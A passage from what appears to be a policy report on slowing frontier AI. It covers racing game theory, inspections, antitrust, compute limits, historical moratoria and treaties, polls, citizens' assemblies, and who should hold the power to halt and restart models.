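The project chose these figures because, in the same example, it puts the risk of an unrestricted race at 75%. For comparison, it notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The calculation won't persuade people who reject the 75% estimate, and it might not persuade people who accept the estimate but think 40% is a reason to stop altogether.

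OpenAI suggests limiting ability more directly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks at one level before moving to the next. UA.News reports that OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability pᵢ at each of N points, then

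perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their models are hard to compare. Perplexity may also not reflect abilities that come from later training, tools or more time to think. OpenAI's proposal does not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

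### Why rivals race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

Country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. If B slows down, A gets 10 by racing instead of 8, and if B races, A gets 3 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both race and get 3, although both would get 8 if they both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

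Now suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting a country that races in secret, early enough for the other to catch up. If they detect it, both countries race and get 3 each. The cheating country's expected payoff is therefore 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4, and the honest country's is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

| | B slows down | B races in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 2.4, 4.4 |
| A races in secret | 4.4, 2.4 | 3, 3 |

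If B keeps the agreement, A now does better by keeping it too, even if inspectors miss some cheating. Keeping it brings A 8, while cheating brings 10 − 7q, where q is the chance of detection, so A does better by keeping it whenever q is above about 29%. But inspections don't remove the need for trust. With 80% detection, A should still race if it is sure that B will cheat, because racing brings 3 and slowing down brings 2.4. A should slow down if it thinks the chance that B will cheat is below about 86%.

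The more racing alone is worth, the better inspections must be. If it were worth 30, because the winner could dominate the other country, q would have to exceed 81%. An agreement may therefore be easier to keep now than when one more model could decide the contest. But if a country racing alone would probably lose control of its own AI, and racing alone were therefore worth only 5, it would have no reason to cheat on a partner that slowed down, even without inspections. So governments' beliefs about the risk of AI may matter as much as their trust in each other.

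In the real contest, the United States is also ahead, so an agreement to stop would preserve its lead, and China might ask for something in return. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could slow down for a while without an agreement and speed up again if China came close. But a country gains very little by racing ahead if poor security lets a rival steal its model.

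American companies face a similar dilemma with one another. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did too, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Scientific American quotes a remark about the likely holdout: "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk backed Amodei's call in September, but endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. A law could solve this problem by fining any company that raced ahead, as long as inspectors could see what it was doing.

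### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree on such rules among themselves could break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal to delay better products could be one. Amodei's September essay acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Six days after he published it, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement.

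AI companies that agree with their rivals to delay a model may not be able to defend the agreement in an antitrust case by arguing that it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

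The law leaves several other routes open. A company may slow down on its own, and competitors may jointly ask the government for regulation. If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though that would not stop private lawsuits. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

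If an antitrust exemption let the leading companies discuss how fast to release models, they could also use the meetings to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer. A government agency that set the pace after hearing from each company separately would reduce that danger.

### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. Its September accord with six AI companies also calls for oversight by company boards, Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Huang signed it. In Axios, Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may improve the chances of stricter rules, but Trump could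 still veto them.

The United States and China have taken some first steps together. In September, the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. It could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. In November, Trump and Xi reached their unwritten understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. China has also called for more international governance, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. None of this commits either country to slowing AI development.

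Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while tightening controls on the chips China can buy. Having fewer chips would slow China's efforts to catch up and give the United States more time for safety work. But the controls could also convince Chinese leaders that talk of safety is a way of keeping them behind. The United States might have to loosen the controls somewhat in exchange for inspections, which would leave it with a smaller lead if the agreement later collapsed.

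### Red lines at the United Nations

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions, or "red lines", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. It calls for red lines that are specific enough to apply and strongly enforced, but leaves scientists and diplomats to choose them.

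Less than four weeks remain, and the closest existing agreements fall well short of what the call asks for. One of its examples is a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them, but did not agree to inspections. Another example is a ban on killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and governments have just extended their talks on this by two years. The call also cites a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance endorsed by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, but it is part of a non-binding recommendation.

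In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a global dialogue between governments. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 despite American opposition. The panel is supposed to publish a yearly summary of evidence relevant to policy, without recommending policies. The dialogue is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and its co-chairs will summarize the discussions. Neither body covers military AI or can adopt binding rules, so neither could meet the call's deadline. The panel could still be useful if governments that distrust each other's scientists came to accept its account of the risks.

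### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether a government that doesn't want to slow AI today will still be able to if it changes its mind later. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Devices on the hardware would check that nobody was using it for prohibited training. People could keep using existing models.

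Such monitoring is feasible now because most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading the chips more widely. Each country would also have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips, which is hard if some of its chips are in secret military sites. Barnett suggests satellite images, electricity use and sales records as partial substitutes for site visits.

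Better methods that reduce the computation needed for training are harder to reverse. Estimates of the reduction for a given level of ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Researchers are also learning to spread one training run across many small groups of chips, each of which could be below the monitoring limit.

Once someone has trained a dangerous model, controlling it becomes much harder. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the trained model can run on a few. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company that deleted a model might be unable to prove it had kept no copies, and it could not recall weights it had published.

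Dependence on AI could remove the political will to limit it. People who rely on AI for work, medical advice or companionship may oppose any restriction, and companies that have borrowed to build data centres will lobby against one. Barnett rates this as difficult to reverse, whereas a government's refusal to allow inspections could change with its leaders. He argues that nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance, so governments should prepare early.

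### How long a computing limit would last

The agreement relies heavily on dangerous models needing a lot of computation to train. Suppose that governments set the limit at one-tenth of what a dangerous model would need today, and that the largest unmonitored group of chips could manage one-thousandth. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a safety margin of m lasts for

t = ln(m)/ln(g) years.

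| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until a run within the limit is dangerous | Until an unmonitored run is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Governments could respond to the first problem by lowering the limit, but the second would require them to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The limit would therefore last for many years only if governments also slowed research into better methods, as in the top row. Barnett accepts this and suggests regular interviews with the fairly small number of leading researchers. Interviews would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and they would not work if AI systems did the research.

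Barnett's agreement would let people keep using existing models on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous, but it defines a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a more harmful one. Amodei says AI's help with AI research is already the main reason for the recent acceleration. If he is right, today's models may be close to meeting that definition, and governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it.

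Ending a pause could also become more dangerous the longer it lasts. Factories would continue to produce chips, and if the agreement collapsed, companies could suddenly use all of them for training. Because of this risk, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for an international deal. Limiting chip production would also reduce the danger, but it would leave people with less computing power for harmless uses.

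Barnett would keep chips in a few places by discouraging direct sales to small buyers and having them rent computing power over the internet. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, but a small number of cloud companies would gain more control over who can use AI. Drago and Laine worry about the same conflict between safety and concentrated power.

Many of Barnett's recommendations don't depend on a decision to slow down. He wants governments to track chips, develop reliable monitoring devices and open talks with China. Fist, Khan and colleagues also favour verification technology and diplomacy, although they doubt that a slowdown is worthwhile. Both sides therefore have some reason to support these preparations, even if they never agree on whether to slow AI down.

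### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses. Scientists widely respected the request. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976.

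The moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment, lasted about seven months and ended with a planned meeting. Most of the researchers worked at universities, knew one another and depended on public grants. Few could make money by breaking the moratorium. Compliance weakened once profits and prestige were at stake. In 1977 *Science* reported that researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the gene for insulin had used a piece of DNA before the authorities approved it. The rules also bound only institutions that received federal money, so compliance was voluntary for private companies.

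Frontier AI is more like the race for insulin than like biology in 1974. Developers have spent enormous sums and compete for customers, and a funding agency can't restrain a company that doesn't need its grants. But AI inspectors would have fewer places to watch, because frontier training still needs huge data centres, whereas an ordinary laboratory could do recombinant DNA work. Asilomar may be most useful as an example of how to end a halt. The biologists used the time to decide which precautions each type of experiment needed, and they relaxed many of the rules later as they gathered evidence of safety. Amodei's principle of matching safeguards to abilities is similar, but biologists could weaken their bacteria so that they wouldn't survive outside the laboratory, and AI developers have no equally dependable way to contain a capable model.

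### Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better guide to agreements between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors checked the numbers, watched the destruction and made visits at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

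The treaty banned every missile of this kind, so inspectors needed to find only one to prove a violation. Missiles are also large and have few innocent uses. The gain from cheating was limited, because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and a few hidden missiles would not have let either dominate the other. In terms of the payoff table, a moderate chance of detection was therefore enough to deter cheating.

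Data centres are at least as easy to find as missiles, and inspectors could watch the gates of a chip factory much as they watched the missile plant at Votkinsk. But AI chips have countless legal uses, so inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing without learning military or commercial secrets. They also can't count copies of a model as they counted missiles before and after destruction, and a country could gain much more by cheating. An AI treaty would therefore need better inspections than the missile treaty had, and would work best if it stopped dangerous models before anyone trained them.

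Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as planned, but its missile ban remained in force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited missile, which Russia denied. No inspectors were left to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement would need inspection rights that last as long as its limits.

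## Who has the right to decide?

Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping to a limit on AI, but people first have to choose the limit and later decide when to lift it. Their decisions depend partly on who they are and how many of them have to agree.

### How the decision rule changes the outcome

Suppose nine developers could each release the same AI system. The system is harmful, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any one of them may release it, it stays off the market only if all nine judge correctly, so the chance of release is

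1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if all nine developers want only what is best for everyone and none is unusually reckless. In their general model, each developer's estimate of a system's value is the true value V plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, the chance that at least one of N developers thinks a system with negative V is worth releasing is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. This chance approaches 1 as N grows, because release depends only on the most optimistic developer's estimate.

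If release requires a majority, at least five of the nine developers must wrongly judge a harmful system safe, and the chance of release falls to about 0.1%. Giving each developer a veto makes it more likely that a good system is blocked. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 61% chance that at least one will block it. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can similarly block a resolution.

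These figures hold only if the developers make mistakes independently. If all nine rely on the same faulty safety test, they will be wrong together, and voting won't help. In the middle column of the table, each developer still has a 10% chance of error, but a shared flaw has a 5% chance of misleading all of them.

| Who must agree to release a harmful system | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
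|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 61% | 42% | 10% |
| A majority | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| All nine | One in a billion | 5% | 10% |

A majority vote is more than 50 times as likely to release the harmful system when the voters' errors are partly shared as when they are independent. AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers and use many of the same tests and outside evaluators, so their mistakes are probably related. They also all profit from releasing models, which pushes their judgement in the same direction. Adding a tenth company would do little about either problem, but a voter with different evidence and no stake in the release could help a good deal.

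A developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own, by demanding stronger evidence when others could release the same system. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a developer should release a system that three others could also release only if the estimated benefit exceeds the typical size of an error. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that sufficiently rational decision-makers need not be affected by the curse. But a company that holds back for this reason may lose customers to one that doesn't.

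One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and colleagues doubt that history supports their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including the public might have favoured Ellsberg. The objection is stronger for warnings about AI than for releases of models, because other experts can correct an employee's mistaken warning, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

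Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should get a vote. A vote among those able to build a system leaves out anyone who thought it too dangerous to build and so never acquired the means. It also leaves out the millions of people the system would affect.

### What makes a decision legitimate

Political philosophers disagree about what gives a person or institution the right to decide for others. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if people would better follow the reasons that apply to them by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. An expert safety board might qualify. Others think legitimacy depends on a fair procedure in which the people affected by a decision help make it. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some people know better than others what to do, but denies that this alone gives them the right to decide, just as knowing what a stranger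 should eat doesn't give a doctor the right to choose the stranger's meals.

A third possible basis is consent. AI users accept a company's terms, but if an escaped agent attacks a hospital's network, the hospital's owner has not agreed to anything. Consent therefore supports a company's authority over its own service much better than its right to take risks with other people's safety. A company also needs little justification to withhold a model that nobody uses yet, but it needs more to release a dangerous model or withdraw one that hospitals depend on.

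The candidates have different strengths on these and more practical grounds.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Often see problems first | Lose money by stopping | Minutes to days | Own the model, but the public didn't choose them |
| Elected officials | Rely on advisers | Answer to voters, but need donors and growth | Days by order, often years by law | Voters can remove them |
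| Regulators | Can hire specialists | Depends on their funding and who can dismiss them | Hours to months | Comes from the legislature |
| Courts | Learn from the parties and their experts | Usually high | Days to years | Strong on what the law allows, weak on policy |
| Scientific panels | Deep but specialised | Members may have ties to AI companies | Usually months | Expertise without a mandate |
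| General public | Knows its own values, but few technical details | High, though campaigns can sway it | Months or longer | Strong if the process is fair |
| Workers, patients and residents | First-hand experience of the effects | Have interests of their own | Immediate where they can refuse or object | Strong for their own work, care or neighbourhood |

A scientific panel might estimate that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but whether a new cancer drug is worth that risk is a question of values, on which the panel's members have no more authority than anyone else. A referendum, however, can't establish whether the panel's estimate is right.

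### Karpf's case against AI executives

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks company leaders should not set the pace even if they mean well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay and accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf argues that this concern comes second to business, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Karpf also thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He expects the company to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

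Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic is admitting evaluators by choice. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money may come from people who have invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply to work at the company they evaluate. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

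Anthropic's record partly supports this view. The company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and its leaked bill was weaker than Amodei's public plan. But Karpf goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already proposed in June that the government should be able to block a model. Evaluators have found faults that companies had missed, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Their work could be useful even if they are not independent enough to decide when a model may be released.

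Karpf's argument also doesn't show that executives should lose the power to stop their own models. Their financial interest makes them likely to stop too rarely, so their decision to stop is easier to trust than their decision to continue.

### The case against unchecked officials

Karpf wants government enforcement, but officials can misuse the power to stop AI. Voters can punish a bad decision only if they hear about it, and the Commerce Department's directive against Fable 5 gave no details of the danger. A government that can take a model off the market can also demand something in return for leaving it there, such as information about users or an end to the company's objections to military work. Governments are also major customers for AI, so they may be reluctant to halt a system that their armed forces want.

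Elections are a weak check on a single policy. A voter who likes a president's economic record but dislikes the president's AI policy has only one vote to express both views. In an AP-NORC poll from the autumn of 2026, 67% of American adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

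Courts can restrain officials, and judges with secure jobs have little to gain from either side. But courts can act only when someone brings a case, and they mostly decide whether an order was lawful rather than whether it was wise. A halt can also end before a court rules, as it did with Fable 5. A law could involve judges sooner by making every emergency order expire unless a judge extends it.

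### What the public wants

In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The AP-NORC poll found fairly similar shares of 64%, 27% and 8%, respectively. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

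Their views on stopping AI depend much more on the question asked. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) each describe a 2025 survey about a pause. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters had to choose between pairs of policies. Common Dreams reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on the Sanders-Casar bill. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette on AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything.

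| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until there are stronger regulations? | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe? | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
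| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% for, 25% against |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligence? | 58% against |

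In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure. Support for a local ban on data centres fell similarly, from 57% to 38%, once the alternative included safety rules. Many voters seem to want someone to control AI and will accept a ban if they are offered nothing else.

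Support for stopping AI also depends on what would be stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few of the 2,051 adults it surveyed in September 2026 wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The low support for a complete stop is compatible with the Data for Progress result, because a person can want better medical AI and still oppose superintelligence. It is harder to see how the country could both slow AI down and outpace China, and respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

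The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, described the technology in its survey before asking about it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on that survey, shows that respondents read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both that and an immediate pause. People may treat such questions as a chance to express concern rather than to choose a policy. Likewise, 86% of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question mentioned no drawbacks.

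Views on who should decide depend just as much on the options offered. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Industry came first, but 61% chose some part of government. When the AI Policy Institute offered only two options, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. The Future of Life Institute's survey included scientific bodies among the options, and international scientific organisations came first, with national agencies close behind.

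The Statement on Superintelligence sets a condition of strong public support, which these results would make hard to apply, since whoever wrote the survey question could influence whether the condition was met. Surveys are better evidence that the present arrangement lacks support. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% of Americans thought that people and organisations representing their interests were leading AI development.

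### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives a small, roughly representative group time to hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one on AI that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers selected 40 of these volunteers by a lottery, weighted partly to correct for their being more educated than the other respondents.

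The 40 participants produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and help for people forced to change careers. They did not want AI to make decisions in their place, and called for limits on how much AI systems can decide on their own. They summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They also wanted people to remain free not to use AI. These positions are more specific than a poll answer, but they leave open which decisions AI may make and who would enforce the limits.

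A smaller exercise in Ireland focused on healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that 24 people met between September and December 2024 in a citizens' jury organised by IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry. The jurors saw AI as a great opportunity for the country but wanted strong laws to ensure that the health service used it ethically.

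Neither group could oblige a government to respond. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). It repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and its vice-chair was still urging the government to set up the assembly (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues report a 2024 survey of 29 European experts, who considered more citizen participation desirable but less likely to happen.

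An assembly has more influence when politicians commit in advance to respond to its recommendations. Ireland's parliament set up a citizens' assembly in 2016 that considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and the government had to respond to each recommendation. The assembly recommended change, a parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and voters repealed the ban in a 2018 referendum, about a year and a half after the assembly first met. A similar process would be fast enough to decide which kinds of risk should justify halting an AI model, but far too slow to decide whether to halt a particular model immediately.

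### How Hollywood writers won limits

Workers can sometimes win limits on AI without a law. The Writers Guild of America, a union representing about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios could not treat AI output as literary or source material, which stopped them from using it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also could not make a writer use AI, and they had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed.

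The contract did not ban studios from using AI, and it left open whether they could train models on writers' scripts. It also ran for only three years, which gave both sides a chance to correct rules that worked badly but meant that the union had to defend its gains again in 2026.

The writers knew how studios might misuse AI because they knew how studios already divided credit and pay. They had a strong claim to a say over their own working conditions, but a weaker claim to decide for audiences and writers outside the union, who had no vote. A hospital union could similarly protect its members by blocking a tool that would help patients, so patients might need a say too.

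The strike worked because studios needed writers. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, the studios could wait out the next strike at little cost. Drago and Laine predict this loss of leverage, which gives workers a reason to bargain early and to turn important protections into law while they still can.

### People in other countries

A decision in Washington can affect people who have no vote there, such as the foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Many philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Bostrom and colleagues add the practical argument that if each country decides alone whether to allow a dangerous technology, the most optimistic government decides for the whole world, so the unilateralist's curse applies to nations too.

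The political philosopher Robert Goodin has pointed out that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so the principle, taken literally, would give everyone a vote on nearly everything. It also isn't clear who would speak for people abroad. An authoritarian government might claim to represent citizens who have never been able to vote against it. And if every country had a veto, good systems would rarely be released.

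Governments could consult people in other countries without giving them a vote. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify the countries affected, consult them and take their comments into account, but it can still go ahead. A similar rule for AI could require a government to share its risk assessment before allowing a dangerous model to be used. The government could also give hospitals abroad notice before withdrawing a model they rely on, except in an emergency.

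People's claim not to be endangered by a model seems stronger than their claim to keep using it. People in Kenya never agreed to bear the risk that an American model might escape, and an American company does not normally owe them its product. But if Kenyan clinics have come to rely on the model with the company's encouragement, cutting them off overnight could also endanger patients.

Consulting people abroad directly would avoid relying on their governments. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* describes options from Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data. The options include a global citizens' assembly and a series of linked discussions around the world. These could advise on the risks people will accept, but they would be too slow for emergencies, and governments could ignore them.

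### Separate powers to warn, halt and restart

No candidate has enough knowledge, independence, speed and legitimacy to make every decision well, which is a reason to give different powers to different bodies. A mistaken warning usually does little harm, so many people can safely have the right to give one. A mistaken halt is more harmful, and a mistaken restart could do irreversible harm.

Suppose three safety officers monitor a model, and each independently has a 10% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong and a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If any one of them may halt the model, they will halt it 27% of the time when nothing is wrong but miss only 0.8% of real dangers. If all three must agree, needless halts fall to 0.1%, but missed dangers rise to 49%. The first rule is better if a halt is short and does little harm. A company or regulator could therefore let any officer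 order a halt that expires after, say, three days unless another body confirms it.

American aviation already separates some of these powers. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and issues recommendations, but the power to ground aircraft belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Transportation Department can reject the board's recommendations but must reply to them in writing within 90 days. However, the FAA also decides when a grounded aircraft may fly again, so in the case of the 737 MAX it judged the repair of an aircraft it had previously approved. Europe's regulator conducted its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

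| Arrangement | Who can warn | Who can halt | Who permits a restart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company control | Staff and invited evaluators | The company | The company | It loses money for as long as the halt lasts |
| Single government agency | Anyone, but the agency decides whether to listen | The agency | The same agency | It can favour or punish a company |
| Aviation model | An independent investigator | The regulator | The same regulator | It may have approved the faulty system |
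| Fully divided powers | Staff, evaluators, users and affected workers | Safety officers or a regulator, for a short time | An independent panel, with appeal to a court | Slower, and each body may leave a problem to another |

If powers were fully divided, elected politicians could set the level of acceptable risk in law, perhaps after consulting a citizens' assembly, and the panel would judge whether a repaired system met it. Politicians would then be responsible for the choice of values, and specialists for the technical judgement. The panel would need its own evidence as well as the developer's test results, to avoid repeating the problem of shared errors. It would also need funding that neither the developer nor the official who ordered the halt could cut off.

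The law would also have to specify what happens if the panel reaches no decision. A divided panel can block a model indefinitely if the model stays off until the panel approves it, but if the model restarts automatically after 30 days, the developer can get it back online by delaying the decision. An indefinite halt might be right for a frontier model that nobody uses yet, while a hospital system might return after 30 days for urgent cases only.
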